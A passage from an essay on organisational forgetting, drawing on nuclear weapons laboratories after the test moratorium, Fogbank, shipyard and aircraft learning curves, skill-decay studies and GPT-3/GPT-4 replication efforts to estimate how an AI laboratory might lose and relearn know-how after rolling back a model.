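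Meanwhile the people with test experience were leaving. Fialka reported in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* that John Richter, a retired Los Alamos designer, could claim 42 devices, while the whole of China had built and tested 45 by the time he left. In 2005 Linton Brooks headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the weapons laboratories and factories. He told Slate, for *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service, and that most of them could retire the next day.

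### How newcomers learned the work

Laura McNamara, another anthropologist, arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there observing and doing research. In *Representing Time* (2002), she explains why the end of testing also disrupted training. The laboratory's work had followed a cycle that began with a new design or a question about an old one and ended six months to five years later with an explosion in Nevada. Physicists, engineers, machinists and technicians worked on each device together. Several projects were always under way at different stages, so at any given time someone was practising each part of the job. Newcomers learned by joining in, and experienced people showed their colleagues that they could still do the work.

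McNamara argues that confidence in the weapons came from trying something new and seeing it work, which showed that the designers' understanding was sound, rather than from firing the same design many times and counting the failures. Gusterson found much the same at Livermore. He writes that tests there evaluated people as well as weapons and determined people's rank in the laboratory.

After 1992 the staff talked about themselves as a dying species. One engineer, when introduced to the anthropologist McNamara, asked whether anthropologists didn't usually study dinosaurs, then said he was one himself. A senior engineer, whose office walls were covered with souvenirs of twenty years of tests, doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test. He asked how anthropologists save a dying culture. The equipment was ageing too, and the Nuclear Museum reports that what remained at the Nevada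 site has fallen into disrepair.

Yet in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers and engineers had gone, but nobody openly questioned whether the weapons would work, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories meant to certify without a nuclear test. She thinks MacKenzie and Spinardi missed how much the survival of a community's knowledge depends on its identity. Several thousand people still believed the country needed their work, and they had spent a decade looking for new ways to assess weapons they could not explode.

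Gusterson describes a similar recovery. Within ten years, Livermore went from insisting it could not vouch for the weapons without tests to insisting it could, and it found new forms of apprenticeship in the stewardship experiments. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, disagrees, concluding that neither Livermore's working environment nor its data systems did much to pass on tacit knowledge. But Buffett was an Air Force officer writing a student paper, and Gusterson's years of fieldwork are better evidence of how people there learned.

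But fieldwork cannot establish whether the new designers' judgement is as good as the old designers' was, and Livermore no longer had a test as simple as whether Collins's laser produced a beam. Designers there told Gusterson that they were confident because the experiments and codes gave consistent results and because they agreed with one another. But people who learned from the same codes might all make the same mistake. Gusterson's colleagues suggested that what matters is whether everyone believes the weapons work. That belief may be enough to deter an enemy, but it doesn't show how much skill the laboratories have kept.

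### Sims on knowledge shared between groups

Benjamin Sims, who also studied Los Alamos from the inside, pays more attention to the divisions within the weapons community. The knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon is divided among many specialist groups, each with its own tacit knowledge. The groups also need to know how to work together, which Sims calls transactional knowledge. A physicist who alters a design, for example, needs to know which engineers the change will affect, what to tell them and how seriously to take their objections.

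With no new weapons to develop during the hiatus, designers and engineers lost some of their tacit knowledge of how to work together. They had to relearn it when a new design project began, although they had not forgotten their own subjects. Stewardship also gave some of them new tacit knowledge. Surveillance, the regular inspection of stored weapons for signs of ageing, became much more important once the laboratories had to keep the same weapons indefinitely, and the people who did it developed judgement that designers in the 1980s had less reason to acquire.

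Sims therefore thinks that simple uninvention is unlikely. In his account, some tacit knowledge decays, people rebuild some of it when they need it, and new work adds more. The laboratory's knowledge may change a good deal, but the laboratory would not return to ignorance.

This is convincing for an institution that stays open. The designers and engineers could relearn how to cooperate because both groups were still employed and a project gave them a reason to meet. If several groups had closed at once, the remaining staff would have had nobody to relearn it with. The laboratory also could not use an explosive test to check how well they had relearned it.

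An accelerated run could damage transactional knowledge in an AI laboratory even if nobody left. The groups that prepare training data, keep the computers running and evaluate the finished model normally have to settle many questions with one another. If research agents settled those questions for six months, each group might keep its own skills but lose the habit of consulting the others. After a rollback, the staff would have to relearn that habit, as the weapons designers and engineers did.

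### Fogbank

Fogbank, a material used in some American warheads, is better evidence of lost skill than the designers' own accounts of themselves, because each batch can be checked against its requirements. The government keeps Fogbank's composition and purpose secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled the production line, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed Fogbank again.

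The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated what happened next and published its findings in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks. Almost all of the original makers had retired or left, and they had kept few records. NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant for trials in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult to make.

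NNSA did not properly carry out its plans to build a new Fogbank plant, test production in a pilot plant and develop a substitute material. The new plant, the first that Y-12 had built for manufacturing in thirty years, opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules that the W76 manager had no authority to settle. NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons. After it found more money in 2004, staff ran fewer trials than planned, although the trials showed that certain techniques made a large difference to the product's quality. NNSA had dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned that the assumption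 "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the staff found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. NNSA told its laboratories and factories to give the material priority, an effort called "Code Blue", but finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping up its technicians' skills. The whole W76 programme was expected to cost about $3.1 billion, so the loss added roughly 2 percent.

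Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in a laboratory journal in 2009. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, NNSA staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety standards. The new Fogbank was too pure to work as intended, because the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in. The staff had to change the new process until the product was as impure as before.

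The original makers did not know that their product depended on this impurity. They could therefore make good Fogbank for years without being able to tell anyone how, and even honest notes would have omitted the impurity's role. Interviewing a retired worker might not have helped either. By contrast, anyone who visited Collins's laser could at least see the short wire. Nobody needed to understand the old process while Y-12 kept it going, so the gap in knowledge was exposed only after the closure.

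Something similar could happen in model training. Part of a run's success might come from an oddity in the data or in an old software version, which no one has noticed because it has always been there. A team that rebuilt the run with cleaner data and newer software could get a worse model even if every engineer had stayed and every log had survived. They would have to experiment to find the cause, as the Fogbank team did, and would then understand the process better than the people who first used it.

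### How much of the delay came from lost knowledge

In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe for Fogbank and had run into the ordinary difficulties of starting to make a complicated material in a new plant, made worse by retirements. This is hard to reconcile with the risk assessment that GAO describes, in which NNSA recognised that it lacked the knowledge and expertise to make Fogbank. The two statements are compatible only if "recipe" means the written instructions, which turned out to be insufficient.

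The disagreement was partly shaped by money, since officials wanted funding for a new warhead and its opponents did not want it funded. Lewis (2008), an arms-control analyst, remarked that officials had talked freely about Fogbank when they thought it might help them get the funding, and went quiet once they had solved the problem. On the opposing side, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cited the recovery as proof that the existing programmes were enough and that Fogbank had only needed some attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's report as showing that bad planning did at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff.

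The dates support the last of these readings. NNSA had estimated that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. The plant opened about a year after its March 2005 target, and by NNSA's account it was making Fogbank successfully from the spring of 2008, so relearning took roughly as long as NNSA had expected. GAO also notes that the delay in opening the plant matches the delay to the warhead almost exactly. NNSA needed two years of practice because knowledge had been lost, but poor management meant it did not have that time before the deadline. A laboratory that assumes it will have to relearn something can apparently estimate fairly well how long that will take, at least when it has old records and a small plant to practise in.

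The same GAO report describes more trouble with an old material, this time in the B61 bomb. NNSA had planned to reuse a plastic part, but found in testing that the plastic failed under certain conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better material but could not make one that held its shape. By then it no longer manufactured the original plastic. Luckily, other B61 bombs were being retired, so staff could take the plastic from those without relearning anything.

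The effort had also been unnecessary. The conditions in which the plastic failed came from a military requirement written in the 1960s, and the armed forces no longer used the bomb that way. The military command responsible should have reviewed the requirement in 2001 or 2002 but did not formally change it until March 2006. The document had survived, but the engineers had no one to tell them that it no longer applied.

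### How far the hiatus went

The American hiatus was a weak test of the 1995 argument, which assumed a complete halt lasting about two generations. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons and for some years stopped designing new ones, but it kept thousands of weapons, the factories that refurbish them and three laboratories, and it spent more money over time. It made none of the institutional changes that Ritchie thinks are needed to unmake a weapons complex. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) was still describing new ways to train its weapons staff and preserve what earlier staff knew.

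Most of these studies also appeared too soon after testing ended. Designers with test experience were still at work when McNamara and GAO wrote, and someone who was 30 at the last test in 1992 would have turned 64 in 2026. The arsenal's continued good reputation is therefore weak evidence against uninvention. It shows that a well-funded institution can replace its main way of working while some of the old experts can still advise, but not how the next generation would do without them.

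Fogbank is the only part of this history in which people actually abandoned something. Even then, NNSA had a pilot plant, old samples to match and the weapons complex to draw on. An AI laboratory that had rolled back a model would usually be in a similar position. It would have lost only particular pieces of its know-how and would still have its budget, its computers and most of its staff. But if it had deleted the withdrawn model and its experimental results, its researchers would have no equivalent of the old samples to compare their attempts with.

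## Shipyards and aircraft plants: how fast know-how decays

The weapons laboratories lost some know-how during a hiatus, but nobody could measure how fast. Factories provide better evidence of the speed of loss because some recorded the labour hours spent on each ship or aircraft. If the hours per unit rise after a slow period, economists can try to estimate how much experience the factory has lost.

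### The learning curve, with forgetting added

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that each aircraft took less labour as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect a "20 percent learning curve", on which the hours per aircraft fall by 20 percent every time total output doubles. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The formula is

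*C* = *A* × *K*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the cost of a unit, *A* is the cost of the first one, *K* is experience (here the number of units built so far) and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. A 20 percent curve has a *b* of 0.322, because 2 to the power −0.322 is 0.8.

In this formula, a plane built ten years ago adds as much to experience as one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience lose value instead:

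*K*(*t*+1) = *r* × *K*(*t*) + *q*(*t*)

Each month the factory keeps a fraction *r* of its experience, called the retention rate, and adds *q*, the units it has just built. If *r* is 1, nothing is lost and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. If *r* is less than 1, a factory that works at a constant pace eventually stops improving, because it loses as much experience each month as it gains. Its experience levels off at *q*/(1 − *r*), which is 25 months' output when *r* is 0.96 and four months' output when *r* is 0.75.

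The table is an example, not data from a real factory. It shows what the model predicts if production stops completely, using a *b* of 0.322 and two retention rates close to published estimates.

| Idle time | Monthly retention rate | Experience left | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.96 | 95% | 2% higher |
| Six weeks | 0.75 | 67% | 14% higher |
| Twelve months | 0.96 | 61% | 17% higher |
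| Twelve months | 0.75 | 3% | about three times as high |

Economists have reached estimates of the retention rate as far apart as 0.96 and 0.75 for the same ships. At 0.75, a factory that closed for a year would have to start almost from the beginning, while at 0.96, managers might not notice the effect of six idle weeks among the usual ups and downs of production.

### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, so economists can compare many yards doing nearly the same job. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the knowledge the yards gained through production faded quickly, and that total output greatly overstated how long the learning lasted. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, gives their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month.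 At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have between 3 and 14 percent of its experience left after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting using data he had assembled from original records in the National Archives. His estimates were much smaller, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo, a second-hand source, gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave between 48 and 69 percent of the know-how after a year.

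The estimates can differ this much because nobody observes experience directly. Economists look for the values of *r* and *b* that best fit a yard's output and labour, so if hours rise for some other reason, the rise may appear in the estimates as forgetting. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship will need more hours even if its workers remember everything about the previous type. Thompson's records were detailed enough for him to allow for changes in what the yards built.

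They also let him check whether the yards had improved as much through experience as others believed. In an earlier study of the same ships, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once he included the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the gain in productivity had also come from letting quality fall. An economist who leaves out the new equipment or the lower quality will credit experience with too much of the improvement. This makes *b* wrong, and because the model estimates *b* and *r* together, *r* may be wrong too.

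Learning and forgetting are especially hard to separate when production is steady. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that the same data might fit a 20 percent learning curve with no forgetting or a 25 percent curve with 5 percent forgetting. To tell which is right, an economist needs data from a factory whose output rose and fell a good deal.

### The Lockheed TriStar

Lockheed built 250 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Demand for air travel was unstable during those years, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained the company's labour hours for 238 of the planes. Hours per plane followed an ordinary learning curve at first. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Hours per plane then rose again to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

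Forgetting fits the timing better than a strike or idle workers. Lockheed had laid people off in the slump and had to train others when orders returned, and hours per plane were highest when output had recovered. If the company had instead kept workers on the payroll with too little to do, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest. Its machinists did strike in the last three months of 1977, but output was already very low by then, and the second peak came more than two years later. When Benkard allowed experience to depreciate, the variation his model failed to explain fell by more than three-quarters.

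Lockheed may also have built more planes when the factory happened to be working well, which would distort the apparent value of experience. He therefore predicted experience from influences on demand and costs that the factory's performance could not have affected, such as world economic output and the price of oil.

Benkard's first estimate of the monthly retention rate was 0.952, which leaves 55 percent of experience after a year. But in 1978 Lockheed had introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, with fewer doors and a different cargo compartment, at about the time forgetting was also raising the hours needed per plane. Once he allowed for the new version, the retention rate rose to 0.960, or 61 percent after a year. He estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first short TriStar took about 25 percent more labour than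 another plane of the original type would have. An economist who overlooks even a small redesign like this one can easily overstate forgetting.

Benkard's estimate of *b* was 0.63, about twice the usual value. With that figure, the twelve idle months in the example would raise the cost of the next unit by 36 percent, even with a retention rate of 0.96. This is an extrapolation, because Lockheed slowed down but never stopped for a year. Slow production may raise costs for reasons other than forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, raised this question from their knowledge of the assembly line, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*.

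### When staff turnover looks like forgetting

A factory can lose experience even if its workers forget nothing, because they may be moved to jobs they haven't done before. Lockheed's agreement with the machinists' union gave senior workers "bumping rights", which let them take junior colleagues' jobs in a layoff. Those colleagues could in turn displace people below them. When a vacancy arose, the company had to fill it from within if possible, then do the same for the job this left open, so one vacancy could change as many as ten people's jobs. Afterwards, many of the same people still worked at the plant but were learning new tasks. Benkard had no employment records for individual workers, so he couldn't separate the effects of these moves from those of forgetting.

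David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had records of which paramedic attended each accident or injury in Mississippi since 1991. They measured performance by the time from the start of a call to the patient's arrival at hospital. When they treated each ambulance company as a single unit, as Benkard had treated Lockheed, they found that it kept about 70 percent of its experience from one quarter to the next. At that rate, a company keeps about 89 percent after a month and about 25 percent after a year.

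They then separated the people who had stayed from those who had left. A company kept about 77 percent of a current paramedic's past experience each quarter, but only 37 percent of a former paramedic's. By their calculation, turnover accounted for about 62 percent of the forgetting. Earlier researchers could easily have underestimated this, because they could allow for turnover only by including the rates at which firms hired and lost staff. Those rates are the same whether a firm loses its best paramedic or a beginner, and in Mississippi, adding them hardly changed the results.

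Poor records can make both kinds of loss worse. David and Brachet point out that without good records, experienced workers have nothing to refresh their memories and new ones can't consult earlier experience.

Fast forgetting may do little damage if experience doesn't improve performance much. David and Brachet found that a paramedic with 50 percent more experience finished a call only about 40 seconds sooner. By the same estimate, a paramedic who lost three-quarters of her experience would take about two minutes longer on an average 36-minute call. This could matter to a badly injured patient, but it is small compared with the tripling of costs in the worst factory example.

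### What individuals forget

Psychologists can measure individual forgetting more directly, by training people in a task and testing them again after a gap. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss of skill immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, enough to move an average trainee to about the 8th percentile of people who had just finished training. However, about half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year.

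*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in the 1998 study lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and much more when researchers measured accuracy (1.02) than when they measured speed (0.33). Some of the cognitive tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, were unlike anything people do at work. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same years, using only skills that involve movement, the average loss of accuracy within a week was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 for all the skills in the original.

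*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months as measured by accuracy, about 13 months as measured by speed, and about 11 months on measures that combined the two. Speed and accuracy are hard to compare directly, because someone who feels rusty may choose to work slowly and make fewer mistakes.

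In the 2023 analysis, people generally kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones, and complex skills better than simple ones. Tatel can't say which mattered more, because the real-world tasks were usually also more complex. Occasional practice seemed to slow the loss of accuracy. These findings are mildly encouraging for people with demanding jobs. Most of the subjects in these studies had only recently learned the skill and, as Tatel notes, seldom practised until it became automatic, so someone who has done the work for years may keep more of it.

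### Relearning

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest studies, which Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another experimenter, Hill, practiced typing daily for five months, then tested how quickly he could relearn the skill 25 and 50 years later, the second time when he was over 80. Both men had lost some of their skill but needed less practice to recover it than they had needed to learn it. These studies were tiny, and the experimenters tested themselves, although Swift found similar results when he trained two other people to juggle.

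People can relearn a skill so quickly that tests underestimate how much they forgot. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people performed better after a gap in practice than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, when people may still have been improving, but 122 were longer. One likely reason is that tests often include several attempts, and people recover some of the skill during the test. Averaging their scores then obscures a poor first attempt, which hardly matters in cycling but does in emergency resuscitation.

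The factory model has no equivalent of fast relearning. It treats a plant that has fallen to 61 percent of its former experience the same as a new plant that has just reached that level. Suppose a plant with a retention rate of 0.96 had levelled off, closed for a year, and then restarted at its old pace. Under the model, it would need nearly three years to regain 90 percent of its former experience. If the same workers came back, they could probably do much better, but if almost all of them had gone, as with Fogbank, the model might be close.

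### Which parts of AI research are similar

Large training runs resemble airliner production in that people do some tasks only rarely. This happened with the TriStar because each plane took 7 to 15 months to complete and workers could spend four weeks on a single assembly. Engineers who train frontier models also have few chances to practise the final stages of a run at full scale. Responding to a failure during a run is more like ambulance work, since a small team must act quickly on a problem it did not choose. It is also a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, and skill at such tasks faded fastest in the 1998 meta-analysis. But the work is complex and people do it for real, both of which seem to help retention.

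A machinist has to repeat the same operation on the next plane, but an engineer who has written a working training program can run it again a year later, though she may have lost the ability to change it safely. Benkard distinguishes industries such as aircraft manufacture, where costs fall mainly because workers get better at repeated tasks, from industries such as semiconductors and chemicals, where engineers keep adjusting the process. Model training seems closer to the second group. When Benkard wrote, economists had documented organisational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which relied heavily on labour and had high staff turnover. A retention rate from those industries may therefore understate how much know-how an AI laboratory retains if it keeps its staff and its code.

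Aircraft makers change their methods as little as possible once production has started, partly because executives believe that even improvements can upset workers' routines. AI researchers change their methods all the time, so their old experience may become less useful even if they remember all of it, much as experience with one TriStar model was only partly useful for another. None of these studies measured the judgement needed to choose a promising experiment or to distrust a surprisingly good result. AI teams don't produce a series of identical units that could be used to estimate how fast that judgement fades.

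The model does help show when a loss might occur around an accelerated run. The laboratory would be gaining experience very quickly, but if research agents did all the work, *q* for the staff would be close to zero. With a monthly retention rate of 0.96, which is only a guess for this kind of work, the staff would retain 78 percent of their earlier experience after six months, and would have lost the rest before anyone withdrew the AI model. After the rollback they would start practising again, and could probably relearn quickly whatever they had once done themselves. They would have no such advantage with methods that only the agents had used.

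## GPT-3 and GPT-4: how hard it was to copy or rebuild a language model

A few teams have tried to rebuild an existing language model, and the effort it took gives some idea of how much they had to work out again, though no AI laboratory has a learning curve like Lockheed's. Outsiders have tried to copy GPT-3 from what OpenAI published. People inside OpenAI, who have the original code and in some cases did the original work, have estimated what it would take to make GPT-4 again.

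### Who managed to copy GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Customers could use it over the internet, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software. The paper did give the model's design and main training settings, so outsiders had much more information than the British laser builders had in 1970.

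Ben Cottier spent much of 2022 researching who had built models similar to GPT-3, and how, for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He consulted about 17 people with experience of the work. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it for another year. Cottier counted nine models roughly like GPT-3 before May 2022, all from well-funded companies or partnerships that included one.

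Cottier knew of only two groups that tried to copy GPT-3 itself. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, using computers that a cloud company lent it for free. Meta succeeded, at least by his definition, with OPT-175B, which it published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

The work was much less difficult than those 23 months suggest. Meta finished training in January 2022 and took another four months to publish. Cottier estimated that the project took 78 days, so Meta had not yet started for most of the time after GPT-3 appeared.

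Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. Once GPT-3 had shown this, they built their own. The builders of helium-neon lasers had also mainly needed to know that the laser would work. However, the laboratories had more than the GPT-3 paper to work from. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

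OPT-175B may not have really been a copy of GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same architecture and scored within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B only just passed, with scores about 2 percent lower on average over 14 tests. Readers told him that people who used both models found OPT much worse. He replied that he probably would not count it as a success if he were starting again.

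There are plainer explanations for the difference than tacit knowledge that OpenAI had and Meta lacked. By 2022 customers were using a later version of GPT-3 than the one in the paper. Meta had also collected its own training text, about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but its training schedule ran to 300 billion, so it would have trained the model on some of the text more than once.

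Even measuring GPT-3's performance was hard. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's models, reports that the Meta team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one reading test, even when they tested GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service. They suspected that the two teams had run the test differently. This failure had nothing to do with training a model. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew how the test had been set up, and a paragraph of instructions might have been enough to reproduce the score.

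### Spending money instead of having experience

Cottier's cost estimates, also from the Rethink Priorities study, suggest how far the second team benefited from coming second.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

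These numbers are rough, and his 90 percent range for the total cost of GPT-3 runs from $15 million to $130 million. Part of the saving was due to chips up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, so not all of it came from what Meta had learned from others.

In both projects, about three-quarters of the computing went to work other than the final run. The GPT-3 paper gave away the settings that OpenAI had arrived at, but this apparently did not spare Meta most of that work. Cottier guesses that knowing all of a model's settings saves a team only about 8 percent of the total computing cost. The team still has to find out whether its own code and machines work properly, and someone else's settings don't help with that.

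Published code helped more, at least for small groups. Meta and EleutherAI both built on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's program for training large language models across many machines. A graduate student who had earlier copied GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same. In that respect the code was much like the machine that replaced the technicians with "golden hands", although one of EleutherAI's main engineers found it frustrating and slow to adapt. Cottier thinks the code that was still missing delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks, perhaps because Meta had more people who could write it.

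He also estimated how far money can make up for inexperience. In 2022, a group with $2 million to spend on computing could copy GPT-3 only if its people and machines were as good as those of the top three to seven laboratories, because it could hardly afford a mistake. With about $10 million, it could afford to fail more often and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models. On these figures, $8 million would replace most of what a leading laboratory's staff knew. Some of that money would go to renting computers like those the leading laboratories owned, so the skill was worth less than $8 million.

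Cottier ranks access to computing as the main obstacle and expertise second, and he estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. But salaries are a poor measure of how scarce a skill is, as he points out, and his figure leaves out the cost of finding people who had it. Two years of experience is a small requirement only while someone is still training large models. After a general halt of the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined, those four people would get harder to find every year.

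### What went wrong while Meta trained OPT-175B

Meta published an unusually full account of its OPT-175B training run. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced that it was releasing all its notes, including a day-to-day logbook, so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The logbook, written by the on-call engineers who kept the run going, is 114 pages long.

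The run used 992 GPUs, the chips on which companies train most large models, and lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, estimates from the amount of computation involved that the job was actually running 52 to 59 percent of the time. Hardware caused much of the trouble. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They think the software restarted itself another 70 times or more. Over two months they replaced more than 100 machines.

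The loss also sometimes shot up and did not come back down. The engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the program changes the weights at each step. This usually worked, but they had to decide how far back to go, because going too far threw away days of work and not going far enough meant the loss shot up again.

During the run, the engineers found a rule for choosing checkpoints. To save memory, OPT stored its weights in a 16-bit number format that rounds very small values to zero. To keep those values from vanishing, the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor, which it adjusted during training. The engineers noticed that when the loss shot up, this factor tended to crash towards zero and the signals in the model's last layer became very large. So they picked checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after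 which the signals shrank.

Anyone can now read that rule in a sentence or two, so in Collins's terms it is relational knowledge. But nobody could have written it down before the run because, as with the thread that held the sapphire, nobody had noticed the pattern yet.

Zhang and colleagues explain their choice of checkpoints well, but for other decisions they mostly report what happened. They lowered the limit on the size of a single update from 1.0 to 0.3 because this "helped with stability". They tried a simpler method of updating the weights, saw progress stall and changed back. Resetting the scaling factor sometimes rescued the run, but not always. They left out parts of a public collection of text because, in trials on a model less than a hundredth of the size, those parts seemed to make training unstable.

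The peak learning rate for OPT-175B looks odd. In Meta's series of nine models, the rate falls or stays level with each increase in size until the last, when it rises from 0.00008 for the model with 66 billion parameters to 0.00012 for OPT-175B. The section on training gives no reason for this, and the engineers then had to lower the rate repeatedly. Perhaps they had a good argument for starting high. If so, a colleague could have explained it in conversation, but a team that had only the final settings would not know whether to copy the higher rate.

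### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded discussion between Sam Altman, its chief executive, and three of the people who had made GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4, and Alex Paino, who had worked on training GPT-4.5, said probably five to ten people.

The "hundreds of people" sometimes said to have made GPT-4 the first time may be the number for GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, quotes Altman as saying that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. If the notes are right, comparing this number with the one for rebuilding GPT-4 doesn't show that the same job had shrunk by a factor of twenty or more, because GPT-4.5 was a new model at a scale nobody at the company had tried, while GPT-4 was older and smaller.

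Paino was in a good position to judge, but he was answering a question in conversation, and nobody had tested his estimate. It is also unclear whom he was counting, though he presumably meant only the people directly in charge of the run, since five to ten people could not also run the data centre, collect the text and maintain the training software.

More importantly, those few people would have OpenAI's code, its data, its computers and everything the company had learned since. By then, part of what the hundreds had known was in the tools. A bug in the GPT-4.5 run shows how such knowledge gets into them. The run kept crashing, perhaps once in every hundred or every thousand steps, which was rare enough to be easy to ignore. It also had several other, seemingly unrelated faults. The team voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the code for adding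 up a list of numbers in PyTorch, the public software library that most AI researchers use. OpenAI mostly used its own code for such operations and fell back on PyTorch's only in unusual cases, which is why the team hit a bug that hardly anyone else did. One engineer found the line and fixed it, and the other faults disappeared too.

After that, nobody at OpenAI needed to know about the bug, because a team of five retraining GPT-4 would have the corrected code. But they would have to find the next bug themselves. Judging by the vote, the experts' intuition was not very good. A habit of not letting small, rare faults go seems to have mattered more, and that is close to what Collins means by a community's standard of what is acceptable.

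The people watching the run also needed judgement that OpenAI had not managed to put into software. One of them compared it to "reading tea leaves", according to Deciphr AI. When asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, the team said about half the time. Someone without their experience would presumably either stop the run too often or learn to ignore the warnings.

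So the estimate doesn't show how much of the know-how was in people and how much was in the tools, because the five to ten people would have both. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give its code to competent engineers who had never trained a large model, and separately ask its veterans to start again without the code. The British bomb project was roughly the second experiment, and it took longer than the original project. Groups that adopted Megatron-LM were roughly the first experiment, although they had only a general program and not the code for a particular model. Paino's answer is good evidence that a small team could repeat a training run that people had carried out themselves, if the laboratory rolled back the model but kept its records. It is much weaker evidence if the laboratory withdrew the records too.

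It also assumes that the people are still in practice. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than the model before it. If that meant a smaller main training run, the engineers who had learned to manage the largest run had no immediate chance to work at that scale again.

### Training records that others can follow

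Since OPT, other groups have published accounts of how they trained their models. The ML Engineering page *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from 2021 to 2023 and calls them one of the best sources for learning how to deal with unstable training runs. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has since written a training playbook, and the non-profit laboratory Ai2 publishes detailed reports on its OLMo models.

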